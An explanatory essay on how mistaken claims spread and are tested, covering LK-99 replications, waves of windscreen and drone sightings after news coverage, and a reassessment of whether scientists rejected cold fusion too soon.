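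Ordinary magnetism explained the tilted flakes. A superconductor can float freely over a magnet and hold its position when the magnet moves. The flakes in the videos usually kept one edge on the magnet. A thin piece of iron does this too, because it tends to line up with the magnetic field, which points upwards above the magnet's pole. Kaizhen Guo, Yuan Li and Shuang Jia reported on 6 August that their own flakes half-floated because they were ferromagnetic, like iron. The engineer at Varda, working with the University of Southern California, found iron and copper sulphide in his material. Some flakes may also have been diamagnetic, meaning a magnet weakly repels them, as it does graphite.

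### Failed replications and pure crystals

The first formal replication attempt appeared on 31 July, nine days after the claim. *Synthesis of possible room temperature superconductor LK-99* (2023), from an Indian group led by Kapil Kumar, reported that the recipe produced the right crystal structure but that the material did not float or strongly repel a magnet. The paper's introduction nevertheless described room-temperature superconductivity in LK-99 as already achieved. A week later the group posted *Absence of superconductivity in LK-99 at ambient conditions*. Timokhin, Chen and colleagues at the University of Manchester also made and tested the material and found no sign of superconductivity (*Synthesis and characterisation of LK-99*, 2023).

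A believer could still say these groups had made bad samples. Abramian, Kuzanyan and colleagues (2023), in *Some remarks on possible superconductivity of composition Pb9CuP6O25*, warned early in August that others would probably struggle to reproduce the result, because the original recipe was likely to produce an uneven mixture. They were right about the recipe, and their warning could have become an excuse for any failure, as impure palladium did in cold fusion. But it also suggested a test, since purer samples should work better if LK-99 was the superconductor.

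On 11 August, Pascal Puphal and colleagues at a Max Planck institute in Stuttgart described the first pure single crystals of LK-99. They grew them by melting a narrow zone of a rod and moving that zone slowly along it, which avoided the copper sulphide impurity. The crystals were purple, had a very high resistance and, without the impurity, showed no sign of superconductivity. *Nature* reported on 16 August that LK-99 was not a superconductor, and that remains the consensus. A few Chinese groups have since reported hints of superconductivity in modified versions of the material, but nobody has shown the full set of signs that physicists expect.

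Few dated forecasts survive to show how belief in LK-99 changed. Bettors on one prediction market briefly put the chance that someone would replicate the result at 60 per cent around the time of the Huazhong video, but that is only one price at its peak. Share prices give a rougher but longer record. Some Korean and Chinese technology shares rose in early August, fell on the 8th and fell again after *Nature*'s article. Speculators may have been betting on one another's enthusiasm as much as on the physics. Most specialists whom journalists interviewed were sceptical from the start, partly because *Nature* had recently retracted another claim of room-temperature superconductivity.

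### Did open sharing help?

The table compares how long each claim took to fail, counting from its announcement.

| | Neutrinos (2011) | LK-99 (2023) | Cold fusion (1989) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detailed public case against it | 7 days | 9 days | 39 days |
| Someone publicly identifies a likely fault | 153 days | 17 days | Rarely, for excess heat |
| Broad or official verdict | 259 days | 25 days | 230 days |

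These milestones are not exactly equivalent, and openness explains only part of the difference. Many laboratories could make LK-99 within days, while only a few detectors could time neutrinos over such a distance, and those at Gran Sasso had to wait for CERN to run the beam again. Sharing the OPERA paper let Cohen and Glashow test its claim against theory within a week, but no reader could have noticed a loose connector from the paper. Someone had to examine the equipment or time the neutrinos with another clock to detect the fault.

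Sharing information about LK-99 did both harm and good. Videos and early papers took the claim to millions of people before anyone had tested it, and the recipe let other laboratories reproduce the impurity along with the compound, much as Pethica's group had reproduced Deryagin's polywater. A tilted flake was also more interesting to watch than one lying flat, so successes probably spread further than failures. But the recipe also let chemists notice the missing sulphur and let Puphal's group change the method to remove the impurity. Volunteers listed failures alongside successes, which nobody had done systematically in 1989, although they could include only announced attempts.

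When a committee of South Korean specialists asked the Korean team behind LK-99 for a sample in early August, the team replied that it would provide one only after a journal had finished reviewing its paper, which could take weeks or months. Testing a sample from the team would have been the most direct way to check the claim, because nobody could have blamed a failure on poor preparation by another laboratory.

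## Waves of public sightings spread by the news

Making LK-99 took a furnace and a few days, but anyone can look at the night sky or a car windscreen. When the news reports something strange there, thousands of people can look for it the same evening, and many will think they see it even if the sky or the windscreens haven't changed.

News coverage makes more people look. It also gives them a category for what they see, so a light they would have ignored becomes a possible drone. If the police then publish a phone number, people who would have kept a sighting to themselves have somewhere to report it. These effects multiply:

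reports = people × share who watch × chance that a watcher makes a mistake × share of mistakes people report

Suppose the same aircraft pass over a town of 100,000 people every night, and none of them is a drone. Normally 1 per cent of people watch the sky, 5 per cent of the watchers mistake a light for a drone, and one in ten of those reports it. That makes 1,000 watchers, 50 mistakes and 5 reports a night. After a story about drones, 10 per cent of people watch, so there are 10,000 watchers, 500 mistakes and 50 reports. A newspaper could truthfully say that reports have risen tenfold, even though the air traffic hasn't changed.

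If the story also makes watchers twice as likely to take a light for a drone (an expectation effect), and a hotline makes them three times as likely to report it, the total reaches 300 a night, 60 times the original number. This doesn't require an information cascade, because the callers are reporting what they saw themselves. When people lose interest, reports can fall just as steeply, as if the drones had left.

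### The Seattle windscreens

In the spring of 1954, car owners in Bellingham, Washington, noticed tiny pits in their windscreens. Slater's *What really happened in the case of the Great Seattle Windshield Mystery* describes the marks as almost imperceptible. Police first suspected vandals with air guns, but similar reports came from other towns, each closer to Seattle, and Seattle newspapers covered them.

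Reports of pitted windshields reached Seattle on a Wednesday evening in mid-April. Seattle Met's *What Pitted Seattle’s Glass* (2020) describes three damaged cars at one junction at 6pm and another report at 9pm, after which drivers began waving down police patrols. The story was on the front page the next day. The sociologists Nahum Medalia and Otto Larsen reported that police had taken 242 calls by the end of Thursday, then took 46 on Friday, 10 on Saturday and none after that. According to Improbable Research's *History of mystery pits* (2008), people blamed cosmic rays, sand-flea eggs and fallout from hydrogen bomb tests.

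People reported 4,294 damaged windscreens to police during the week (Futility Closet, 2010). Officials examined 15,000 cars and found damage on more than 3,000, or about one in five (WOSU, 2015). Nobody had counted pits before the scare, so nobody could tell whether one in five was unusual. If one ordinary car in five has a pit, a driver who checks a single car has a 20 per cent chance of finding one, and someone who checks 20 cars has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one.

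The ages of the cars were a better test. Fallout should have marked new and old windscreens alike, whereas wear builds up over the years. The police found most of the pits in older windscreens. James Ashley, a glass expert, thought the epidemic was psychological. He said that windscreens had always had marks, and that anyone who heard the rumours and rushed out to look had a fair chance of finding some.

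The police laboratory attributed the reports to "5 per cent hoodlum-ism, and 95 per cent public hysteria". A Center for Inquiry article on such episodes (2000) uses "mass hysteria" only for outbreaks in which people report symptoms of illness, and calls other shared false beliefs collective delusions. Even "delusion" is a little unfair to the drivers, because the pits they saw were real, though not new as they believed.

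The wave may have ended so quickly partly because drivers needed to check their cars only once. Anyone could also re-examine the same pits later, whereas new lights appear in the sky every night and leave nothing to examine by morning.

### Drones over New Jersey

On 18 November 2024, people in New Jersey reported several unidentified drones near important infrastructure. Two days later the FBI opened an investigation, and on 3 December it set up a tip line because calls about drones were overwhelming the emergency services. By 14 December the line had received about 5,000 tips, roughly 450 a day, according to an FBI official in the White House's *Background Press Call on the Ongoing Response to Reported Drone Sightings* (2024). Investigators considered fewer than 100 worth pursuing.

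The calls came before the tip line, so it can't have started the wave. But the FBI's public appeal was itself news, and Reason's *Newly Released Documents Show What the Feds Knew* argues that the appeal set off much of the alarm, because it covered an area that included Donald Trump's golf resort and the media began to report the drones as a possible threat to the president-elect.

Many of the other 4,900 tips may have contained too little to check, so the low number of leads doesn't show that they were false. But officials had other evidence. The FBI's observation teams found that every large fixed-wing "drone" they investigated was a crewed aircraft. Analysts who mapped the sightings found them densest along the approach paths to the three big airports around New York, though the map alone is weak evidence because sightings would also be denser where more people live. A drone-detection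 radar that the Department of Homeland Security had sent to the state police also found nothing unusual.

On 16 December the federal agencies attributed the sightings to lawful drones and to ordinary planes, helicopters and stars, in a joint statement reprinted by AAAE (2024), an association of airport executives. Some people who reported drones had therefore seen one, but were wrong to think it was sinister. Military officials had also confirmed sightings over two bases, Picatinny Arsenal and Naval Weapons Station Earle. These came from trained guards but were all visual.

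Reason later obtained slides that the Transportation Security Administration had presented on 17 December. They compared particular reports with flight records:

- **Three drones near a car crash on 26 November.** Firefighters had told a medical helicopter to stay away. Three airliners or other commercial aircraft were approaching a nearby airfield at the time, and seemed to hover in formation because they were flying almost straight towards the people watching.
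- **Drones near a nuclear plant on 12 December.** A military helicopter, a small propeller plane and flights from Philadelphia had passed over.
- **A drone spraying grey mist the same day.** This was a propeller plane in turbulence, with water condensing in the swirling air at its wing tips.
- **Nightly swarms over the sea.** Planes bound for Kennedy airport made an S-shaped turn offshore, and seemed to hover as they flew towards the coast and then away from it.

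These explanations are good because they predict what a witness should have seen at a particular place and time. But they cover only four cases out of thousands, and officials may have chosen ones they could explain. The War Zone's *What Cops Saw Chasing Down Jersey Drones Detailed in New Documents* describes police records that include some sightings that are harder to explain as planets or low-flying cargo planes.

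The government also did not publicise most of its explanations. The public learned about the grey mist on 31 December, but Reason found no sign that anyone had publicised the explanation for the drones at the crash. On 28 January 2025, the new administration gave a different account, saying that the aviation authority had authorised large numbers of the drones for research and other purposes and that many others belonged to hobbyists, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Says There's No Problem With Drones Over New Jersey* (2025). CBS News' *New Jersey congressman calls on FAA to release more details* reported that a congressman from the state had asked for the details. Without dates and flight paths, nobody could compare these drones with the sightings.

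### European airports in 2025

Copenhagen Airport closed for about four hours on 22 September 2025 after staff reported drones. Europe had better reasons than New Jersey to suspect an attack, since Russian drones had entered several countries' airspace that autumn. The next day Danish police said a skilled pilot had flown two or three large drones over the airport, according to the Associated Press' *Danish police investigate after drones flew over Copenhagen Airport for hours* (2025). Burke and Silk's *Denmark PM* (2025) reported that the prime minister called it the most serious attack yet on Denmark's critical infrastructure.

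Many reports then came in from the rest of the country. Police in central and western Jutland received more than 900 in nine days. According to B.T.'s *Midt- og Vestjyllands Politi har ikke fundet beviser for droner* (2026), the police said a large share were very probably helicopters, planes or satellites, though they could not rule out illegal drones in some of the others.

The original sighting now looks doubtful too. sUAS News' *The Drone That Wasn't* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the Danish outlet Frihedsbrevet, describes the first witness as an airport worker who had never seen a drone in real life. She reported a square object about 1.5 metres across, with a propeller at each corner, and a smaller, faster one. Police experts studied a colleague's phone video and concluded that the large light was a training plane and the small one a reflection inside the lens. If they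 were right, and the video shows what she saw, she imagined the propellers. Later that evening, another worker mistook the police helicopter looking for drones for a drone. Searchers at Caltech were similarly misled by something they had brought themselves in 1989, when Reginald Penner's watch set off a Geiger counter.

In June 2026, after nine months, Copenhagen police closed the case without identifying any suspects. *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* (Jeppesen and Rasmussen, 2026) reported that they could neither confirm nor rule out drones. By then, eight of Denmark's 12 police districts had reached conclusions, and B.T.'s *Medie* (2026) reported that none could establish that illegal drones had been present. One district had checked radar, phone data and security cameras.

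The Danish armed forces were more definite, concluding in several cases that the objects were drones. Their units made about 200 reports between 22 September and 6 October, according to B.T.'s *Forsvaret konkluderer at der var droner i Danmark* (2026). The defence minister cited technical information as well as soldiers' reports. But B.T.'s *Skuffede forsvarsordførere savner tydeligere svar i droneevaluering* (2026) quotes one member of parliament's complaint that the technical evidence had gone to the police, so he had seen none to support the soldiers' reports.

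Both findings can be right. They partly concern different places, and police need stronger evidence than an army does when it reviews its own performance. Soldiers are also probably better observers than most of the public, but they had heard the same news and were on guard against drones.

The Dutch newspaper Trouw reviewed about 60 incidents in 11 countries between August and November 2025. The Moscow Times' *Majority of Reported Drone Incidents in Europe Not Linked to Russia* (2025) summarises the results:

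| Finding | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Russian drones, shot down or identified from debris | 4 |
| Hobbyists' or tourists' drones | 3 |
| Objects that were not drones | 11 |
| No way to verify what was there | 40 |

The four Russian drones were in Poland, Romania and Moldova, not at western European airports. In Belgium, prosecutors were still investigating about 40 incidents the following spring and had not established where any drones came from. According to sUAS News' *Pano Investigation* (2026), the defence minister had given a newspaper a video of a supposed drone over Brussels airport that showed a police helicopter, and the correction took weeks.

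### Why a few real drones make false reports harder to identify

Of the 18 incidents Trouw could classify, 7 involved drones and 11 didn't. Those proportions don't show how the other 40 would divide. An airliner leaves a flight record, so investigators can often explain a report it caused. A small drone that flies home may leave no trace, so a correct report of one could easily remain unexplained. A report caused by a reflection or a bright star could also remain unexplained if the witness was vague about the time and direction.

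If investigators can explain 90 per cent of the 300 false reports the town receives each night, 30 remain. If a real drone then flies over one night and six people report it, and investigators can't explain those reports either, 36 remain. Chance alone would often change the number by five or six from one night to the next, so 36 is hardly different from 30. Even if investigators knew there had been a drone, any one of the unexplained reports would have only a one in six chance of being about it.

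Real drones also make false reports more believable. Officials in Seattle could say that nothing had happened to the windscreens, but officials in New Jersey and Denmark could not honestly say that there were no drones, and "we can't rule it out" does little to discourage people from looking. A year after the Copenhagen closure, Luxembourg had a drone alert too. In *Alerte aux drones*, Marques (2026) reported in November that a detailed official analysis could neither confirm nor rule out drones there either.

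### How far the comparison with laboratories goes

In these waves, as in the spring of 1989, many people looked at once and news outlets favoured those who found something. But a laboratory could run a cell with ordinary water to see how much heat its method produced without deuterium, while people watching the sky had no such control. Someone could have created one by asking volunteers to report drones on nights when radar showed only ordinary traffic, and counting the false reports.

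Neutron counters misled many laboratories, but physicists could at least test them against a known source. Without a similar test for witnesses, nobody knows how often a person looking at the night sky sees a drone that isn't there. Witnesses also can't repeat a sighting the way an experimenter can repeat a run. Even professionals often have nothing better than a witness. LVNL, the Dutch air traffic control organisation, explains in *Drone safety events* that the pilot's report is the only information it has about a drone incident.

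Someone who makes a mistaken report also faces few consequences. The Georgia Tech team had to withdraw its neutron claim in public, but someone who mistakes a plane for a drone usually never finds out. The mistake may harm other people, like the crash victims waiting for the helicopter in New Jersey. By 18 December 2024, the FBI and state police there were urging people not to shine lasers at aircraft or shoot at them.

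Airports have good reason to act on weak reports, because a collision would be far worse than a delay. Euronews counted more than 24 airports in 12 countries affected by drone incidents in the autumn of 2025. If airports close whenever there is a small chance of a drone, the number of closures mostly measures how many reports came in and how cautious the airports were.

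## Whether the rejection of cold fusion was also herd behaviour

Scientists can follow one another in rejecting a claim as well as in confirming it. Most of the people who dismissed cold fusion in 1989 had never tried the experiment themselves. Messinger and colleagues argue that scientists made up their minds too soon and on poor evidence, then treated the subject with so much contempt that few people dared to reopen it.

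Jonah Messinger, Florian Metzler and Huw Price have a stake in the answer and acknowledge it, calling their history "partial" in both senses of the word. Messinger and Metzler belong to an MIT team in a US government programme on low-energy nuclear reactions (LENR), another name for cold fusion. Both received some funding from the Anthropocene Institute, which promotes clean energy. Price is a Cambridge philosopher who has defended the field in print since 2015. All three declare that they have no relevant financial interests.

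### The argument that scientists rejected it too soon

Messinger and colleagues say that most of the "failed replications" of 1989 were not replications, because the experimenters had no full protocol. Fleischmann and Pons's short paper omitted or only vaguely described how to prepare the palladium, load it with deuterium and calibrate the cell. Even their patent application, which became public about a year later, lacked many of the details.

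The lack of a proper description of the experiment is a good reason to give any single failure less weight, but it applies equally to the successes. Peter Hagelstein, an MIT researcher who takes cold fusion seriously, told Messinger and colleagues that the groups with positive results had also mostly worked without one. If using an improvised cell disqualifies a negative result as a replication, it also disqualifies a positive one. Harwell found nothing even though it had Fleischmann's help.

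The second complaint is that scientists rejected cold fusion too quickly. David Goodstein, a Caltech physicist with friends on both sides, thought his colleagues had conclusively rejected it at Baltimore, five weeks after the press conference. Messinger and colleagues think the rejection took longer. At the October workshop in Washington, the two chairmen said that artefacts and errors could not explain the effects. One was Paul Chu, known for the yttrium superconductor, and the other came from Texas A&M, where two groups had reported heat.

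The government panel was also less united than its report suggested. Its co-chair Norman Ramsey, who had just won a Nobel prize, threatened to resign unless his colleagues added his preamble. In it, he warned that "even a single short but valid cold fusion period would be revolutionary", and that nobody could yet say that all the claims had been proved or disproved.

Still, a quick verdict can be a careful one. Laboratories needed less than a month to show that LK-99 was not a superconductor. According to Engineering & Science, Caltech's search for cold fusion took over a nuclear astrophysics facility for months, so its chemists and physicists can hardly have dismissed the claim without testing it.

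Messinger and colleagues are more convincing about the ridicule. In March 1990, an editor at *Nature* wondered in print whether "unrestrained mockery" would have ended the affair sooner. Julian Schwinger, a Nobel prizewinner in physics, had submitted a paper in August 1989 on how cold fusion might work and how to test it, without taking a position on whether Fleischmann and Pons were right. He resigned from the American Physical Society because of the reviewers' contempt.

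Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, describes the rejection of cold fusion as a reputation trap, in which scientists who examine the evidence risk their reputations, and those already in the field can't recover theirs by argument because respected scientists don't listen to them. The physicist Brian Josephson complains in a letter, *Cold fusion*, that journals set an unusually high bar for papers on the subject and so hid the positive evidence from most scientists.

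A reputation trap could last much longer than an information cascade. A cascade breaks when good contrary evidence appears, but if looking at the evidence is risky, it may never reach the people it could persuade. The rejection also isolated cold fusion researchers, which may partly explain the low quality of some later work. Goodstein observed that they seldom criticised one another, for fear of helping their enemies, and that crackpots flourished as a result.

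How much of the rejection was herding depends on which people we mean. The laboratories that ran cells had their own measurements, and most of the critics at Baltimore had reasons they could explain. Many other people deferred to them. *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, admits that the question is "above my pay grade" and accepts the consensus for the time being, adding that nobody has detected the expected gamma rays. (The missing neutrons are a better objection, because this kind of fusion seldom gives off gamma rays.) Deferring to experts is a sensible way for an outsider to form an opinion, but the number of people who do it is not further evidence against cold fusion.

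### The cost of missing an energy source

Messinger and colleagues think the worst mistake was to ignore what was at stake. A cheap, clean source of energy would be so valuable, they argue, that scientists should have kept looking unless they had convincing evidence that there was nothing to find. The panel instead asked whether there was convincing evidence for cold fusion.

Suppose cold fusion would be worth $10 trillion if it were real, and the chance that it is real is 1 in 10,000. Its expected value is $1 billion, so a $10 million research programme is worth funding if it has more than a 1 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. But if the chance that cold fusion is real is one in a billion, the expected value falls to $10,000, which is too little to justify the programme. The argument therefore depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure. Without a lower limit on that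 probability, governments that accepted the argument would also have to fund every inventor who promises free energy.

Price's own record shows the opposite risk, that of giving a doubtful claim too much credit. In 2015 he wrote that fraud or a large, persistent error looked increasingly unlikely to explain the results of Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who claimed to have a commercially useful cold fusion reactor. More than ten years later, nobody is selling power from such a reactor.

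The calculation supports funding careful experiments, but it doesn't show that the claim is true. The panel also favoured modest support for such experiments, so the two sides agree more on this point than their language suggests. Some researchers in the field complain that the money never came. If they are right, funders are more to blame than the panel.

### How many cathodes were enough?

Fleischmann and Pons reportedly said in 1989 that only 10 to 20 per cent of their palladium cathodes gave excess heat. Messinger and colleagues repeat Hagelstein's point that MIT's well-known negative result came from a single cathode. If 15 per cent of cathodes work, a test of one cathode will fail 85 per cent of the time, so MIT's result alone is very weak evidence against excess heat.

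The table shows the chance that every cathode fails, if the tests are independent:

| Share of cathodes that work | 1 cathode (as at MIT) | 11 cathodes (as at Harwell) | 46 cathodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 31% | 1 in 130 |
| 15% | 85% | 17% | 1 in 1,750 |
| 20% | 80% | 9% | 1 in 29,000 |

If 15 per cent of cathodes work, a laboratory must test 19 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. Few laboratories tested that many, but several together could easily do so. If 46 independent tests all failed, bad luck would be a very poor explanation.

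A defender of cold fusion can reply that the tests were not independent. In December 1993 Francesco Scaramuzzi, the Italian physicist who had reported neutrons from titanium, told colleagues in Rome that American and Japanese groups had found the missing condition. He said excess heat never appeared when the palladium held fewer than 0.85 deuterium atoms per palladium atom, but nearly always appeared above that level, which was very hard to reach.

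Suppose one laboratory in five has a method that reaches this threshold, and that three-quarters of its cathodes then work. The other laboratories never succeed. On average 15 per cent of cathodes still work, but failures now cluster by laboratory. If four laboratories chosen at random test 46 cathodes between them, the chance that all 46 fail is about 41 per cent, which is the chance that none of the four has the right method. The strength of the evidence therefore depends mostly on how many different methods people tried, and testing another dozen cathodes in the same way adds very little.

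A loading threshold is a much better defence than an unknown impurity, because chemists can measure the loading (the ratio of deuterium to palladium) before they look for heat. It also leads to a prediction that could easily fail. If heat nearly always appears above a loading of 0.85, any competent laboratory that reaches that level should see it, and the effect should have become routine soon after 1993. Yet Messinger and colleagues describe the field as still looking for a convincing reference experiment 30 years later. Either reaching the threshold isn't enough by itself to produce heat, or the early reports of the threshold were wrong.

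### Disputed negative results

Supporters have also gone back to the best-known negative experiments and argued that some of them produced excess heat. Krivit collects these criticisms in *Analysis of 1989 Experiments That Allegedly Disproved "Cold Fusion"*. Most come from people who already thought the effect was real.

After 161 hours, one cell in Caltech's cold fusion experiments was 9.39°C warmer than its surroundings on an input of 0.595 watts. Earlier in the run, each watt had warmed the cell by 14.0°C. At that rate, the cell would have been putting out 0.671 watts, 13 per cent more than it took in. Nathan Lewis's group concluded instead that the cell was losing heat less easily, so that each watt now warmed it by almost 16°C. Melvin Miles and Benjamin Bush, of the Navy's China Lake laboratory in California, objected that this way of calibrating would hide any real excess heat.

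They were right that the method assumes what it is supposed to test. But their own calculation assumes that the cell's heat loss stayed the same for a week, and an open cell's heat loss changes as the liquid level falls. We can't tell which assumption is correct from the temperature and input power alone. To find out, someone would have to measure how much an extra watt from a heater warmed the cell at that moment.

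In a draft of MIT's results dated 10 July 1989, the curve for the heavy-water cell lies mostly above the line for zero excess heat. In the draft dated 13 July, which the team published, the curve is centred on that line, while the ordinary-water curve has hardly moved. Eugene Mallove, an engineer and science writer, accused the team of shifting the heavy-water curve to hide the excess heat.

The team's correction for the falling liquid level could explain the shift without any dishonesty, although it could also have hidden a slow rise in heat. The experiment's limited sensitivity is a more serious problem. MIT's calorimeter could detect about 0.04 watts, and Fleischmann and Pons had reported about 0.08 watts from a similar cathode at a similar current, so a cell that worked as they claimed would have produced only about twice the smallest detectable signal. MIT's experiment is therefore weak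 evidence against excess heat, though the first draft doesn't give good reason to believe the heat was real.

Michael Melich of the Naval Postgraduate School and the physicist Wilford Hansen examined the raw data from 16 Harwell cells. In one heavy-water cell they found more than ten periods when "an unexplained power source or energy storage mechanism may be operating". An energy storage mechanism would not be fusion. Anyone who searches weeks of readings from 16 cells will find some odd periods by chance, much as physicists find bumps when they search a wide range of energies. Melich and Hansen would have needed to apply the same search to the control cells and find fewer such periods to show that the ones they found mattered.

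These criticisms reduce the weight of three influential negative experiments, but they don't make the results positive. Other negative results, including those from closed cells, would remain.

Two sceptics, Lewis and the physicist Richard Garwin, made the most useful inspection when they visited Michael McKubre's laboratory at SRI in October 1993. They reported that one cell had apparently produced about 3 per cent excess heat. The excess seemed to be around 0.5 watts, peaking at 1 watt, with an uncertainty of only 0.05 watts. They wrote that they had found "no specific experimental artifact" responsible.

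This should have interested more people than it did. But Krivit's summary goes too far in describing the visit as confirmation of excess heat. Two visitors can miss a fault in a day, since OPERA's own team missed a loose connector for three years. The visitors also mentioned a researcher at Fermilab whose data were excellent and who saw no heat.

Krivit also includes an unpublished report from the oil company Amoco. Its researchers ran a closed cell for about two months late in 1989 and measured 50 kilojoules of excess energy, with tritium at three times its starting level. By their own calculation, the tritium accounted for only about five billionths of the energy. If the heat was real, the cell is an exception to Morrison's finding that only open cells gave positive results. But without a published paper, outside scientists couldn't examine the experiment properly.

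### Lonchampt's exact copy

In 2008 McKubre complained that his own field had neglected replication. As far as he knew, only one group had ever tried to copy the original experiment exactly. This was a team of French engineers led by Georges Lonchampt, who set out to master Fleischmann and Pons's method before changing anything. McKubre reported that they succeeded and found:

- up to 5 per cent excess heat below 70°C;
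- about 10 per cent between 70 and 99°C;
- up to 150 per cent when the cell boiled.

Lonchampt's team put the maximum error at 1 per cent of the input power. If that is right, these results are strong evidence that Fleischmann and Pons reported their measurements accurately and that others could reproduce them.

Copying an experiment exactly also reproduces any fault in it, as happened when Brian Pethica's group followed the recipe for polywater. Lonchampt's team thought its error would be largest at high temperatures, where the excess heat was also largest. Heat is especially hard to measure in boiling cells. The experimenter can calculate it from the amount of liquid lost, but liquid that leaves as droplets takes much less energy than steam. If a cell with no excess heat lost 60 per cent of its liquid as spray, the calculation would give 2.5 times the real output, or an apparent excess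 of 150 per cent.

That is a lot of spray, and chemists can check for it, because the lithium salt leaves with droplets but stays behind when water turns to steam. Spray also would not explain the smaller amounts of excess heat below boiling. Someone would need to test the same cell in a different kind of calorimeter to tell a real effect from a copied error.

### Later reviews and Google's search

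In 2004 the US Department of Energy asked 18 reviewers to assess a paper by Hagelstein, McKubre and others that set out the best evidence for cold fusion. A third of the reviewers were at least somewhat convinced that nuclear reactions occurred at low energies. Nearly all thought that funding agencies should consider well-designed individual proposals.

Messinger and colleagues reasonably conclude that the reviewers did not regard the field as pseudoscience. But two-thirds of the reviewers remained unconvinced after reading a case prepared by the field's own supporters. If scientists had rejected cold fusion mainly because they had never seen the evidence, we might expect more of them to change their minds once they saw it.

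Google then funded a much larger test between 2015 and 2019, with about a dozen projects and 30 researchers. *Google Funds Cold Fusion Research* puts the cost at roughly $10 million. The researchers kept their work secret until they published in *Nature*. They had found no evidence of any effect that ordinary causes couldn't explain.

They left open the possibility of cold fusion and considered the debunking of 1989 "perhaps premature", because nobody, including themselves, had credibly produced the conditions in which it is supposed to occur. Messinger and colleagues add that the teams, like laboratories in 1989, lacked the original protocols.

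Google's result is therefore weak evidence against heat at very high loading, but it casts some doubt on the claim that others had already reached that loading and seen heat nearly every time. A well-funded group that wanted to find the effect, and was free to consult people in the field, still couldn't reproduce the conditions.

In 2023 ARPA-E, the US government's agency for early-stage energy research, announced about $10 million for eight LENR projects. It wanted one experiment that would work on demand in any laboratory, and it preferred nuclear radiation as evidence over heat, which is easier to mismeasure. Messinger and colleagues cite one project's measurements on metal foils as an early sign of success.

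### Faster fusion under a beam

The foil measurements followed an experiment at the University of British Columbia led by Curtis Berlinguette, who had also worked on Google's programme. His team fired deuterium into a palladium target while an electrochemical cell pushed in more from the other side. The university's *Thunderbird Reactor* (2025) reports that switching on the cell raised the fusion rate by 15 per cent.

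Existing physics can explain this, because a target that holds more deuterium gives the beam more to hit. The output was also only about a billionth of a watt for every 15 watts of input, according to Nature Asia. That is roughly 1,700 fusions a second. Fleischmann and Pons had claimed 10 billion times as much power from each cubic centimetre of palladium, without a beam.

The foils gave a more surprising result. Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime*, fired slower deuterium at palladium and titanium. Two nuclei repel each other, but quantum mechanics gives them a small chance of tunnelling through the barrier between them. Electrons in the metal can partly screen the repulsion, as if the nuclei had collided with more energy:

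chance of tunnelling ∝ e^(−31.4 / √(E + U))

Here E is the collision energy and U is the boost from screening, both in thousands of electronvolts (keV). At the lowest energy in the experiment, 0.25 keV, a boost of 1.7 keV multiplies the chance of fusion by about 3 × 10¹⁷. This factor sounds enormous mainly because the chance without screening is almost zero.

With a fixed boost of 1.7 keV, the chance of fusion should still fall nearly 500-fold as the energy drops from 2 to 0.25 keV. Instead, the measured yield levelled off below about 2 keV. At the lowest energies it was more than 10¹⁸ times the theoretical value for bare nuclei. The team saw this in both metals and detected the protons that ordinary fusion should produce. Neutron measurements confirmed the proton results only at higher energies, so a separate check on the plateau would be valuable.

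The team doesn't know the cause. Czerski, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal deuteron-deuteron fusion in metallic targets*, found similar plateaus and attribute them to fusion in tiny tracks that the beam creates in the metal. If they are right, the beam supplies the tracks as well as the deuterium, and there is no reason to expect the same process in a cell without a beam. They nevertheless see commercial possibilities. Berkeley Lab's *When It Comes to Fusion, Materials Matter* (2026) mentions a more modest use, in compact neutron sources for scanning cargo and treating patients.

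These experiments support the idea that a metal can change how fast nuclei fuse, but not the 1989 claim of excess heat. Even the slowest deuterium in the beam collided with about 10,000 times the typical thermal energy at room temperature. In the part of the experiment closest to the original claim, Karahadian and colleagues ran the electrochemical cell without the beam and detected no protons or neutrons above the background. They were not measuring heat, and their cell differed from Fleischmann and Pons's, so this result doesn't rule out every version of cold fusion.

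### Musser and Price

In the spring of 2026, Price replied on social media to an article by the science writer George Musser about scientists' aversion to risk, and cited the new history of cold fusion. Musser was intrigued, and that November Quanta Magazine published the resulting essay, *Is There Anything Left in the Dream of Cold Fusion?* (2026).

According to Musser, Price thinks scientists have been too dismissive of cold fusion and also of the suggestion that they have been too dismissive. A journal had just rejected the history, which Musser says seemed to prove the point. The rejection is weak evidence, since journals reject papers for many reasons, including good ones.

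Price can make a strong case without assuming that the heat was real. If scientists expect ridicule for looking, a lack of good evidence means less than it would in an ordinary field. In 1993, Lewis and Garwin could not explain the heat SRI reported, yet few physicists followed it up. When Google gave researchers some protection, respected laboratories took part, and some of the same people later found an effect in metals that standard models had not predicted. Scientists might have found it sooner if the subject had carried less stigma.

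Musser sees a future for a different kind of cold fusion in research on exotic atoms, a thriving programme that will not solve the energy crisis but could teach physicists something new. In one kind of exotic atom, a muon replaces the electron and orbits about 200 times closer to the nucleus, which allows two nuclei to come close enough to fuse without great heat. Physicists accept this process because they can detect its products. This is a good reply to the charge of prejudice, since it suggests that they objected more to Fleischmann and Pons's evidence than to the idea of fusion in cold matter.

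The long search for excess heat also counts against Price. Toyota, Mitsubishi and Nissan all invested in the field, and they had little to fear from physicists' mockery and much to gain from a new source of energy. A reputation trap can explain why universities stayed away, but it does not explain well why companies have not produced a reactor. The Japanese company Clean Planet has been developing an industrial boiler with the manufacturer Miura since 2021. A boiler that reliably gave out more heat than its inputs could explain would be hard to ignore, but Messinger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet released a working device.
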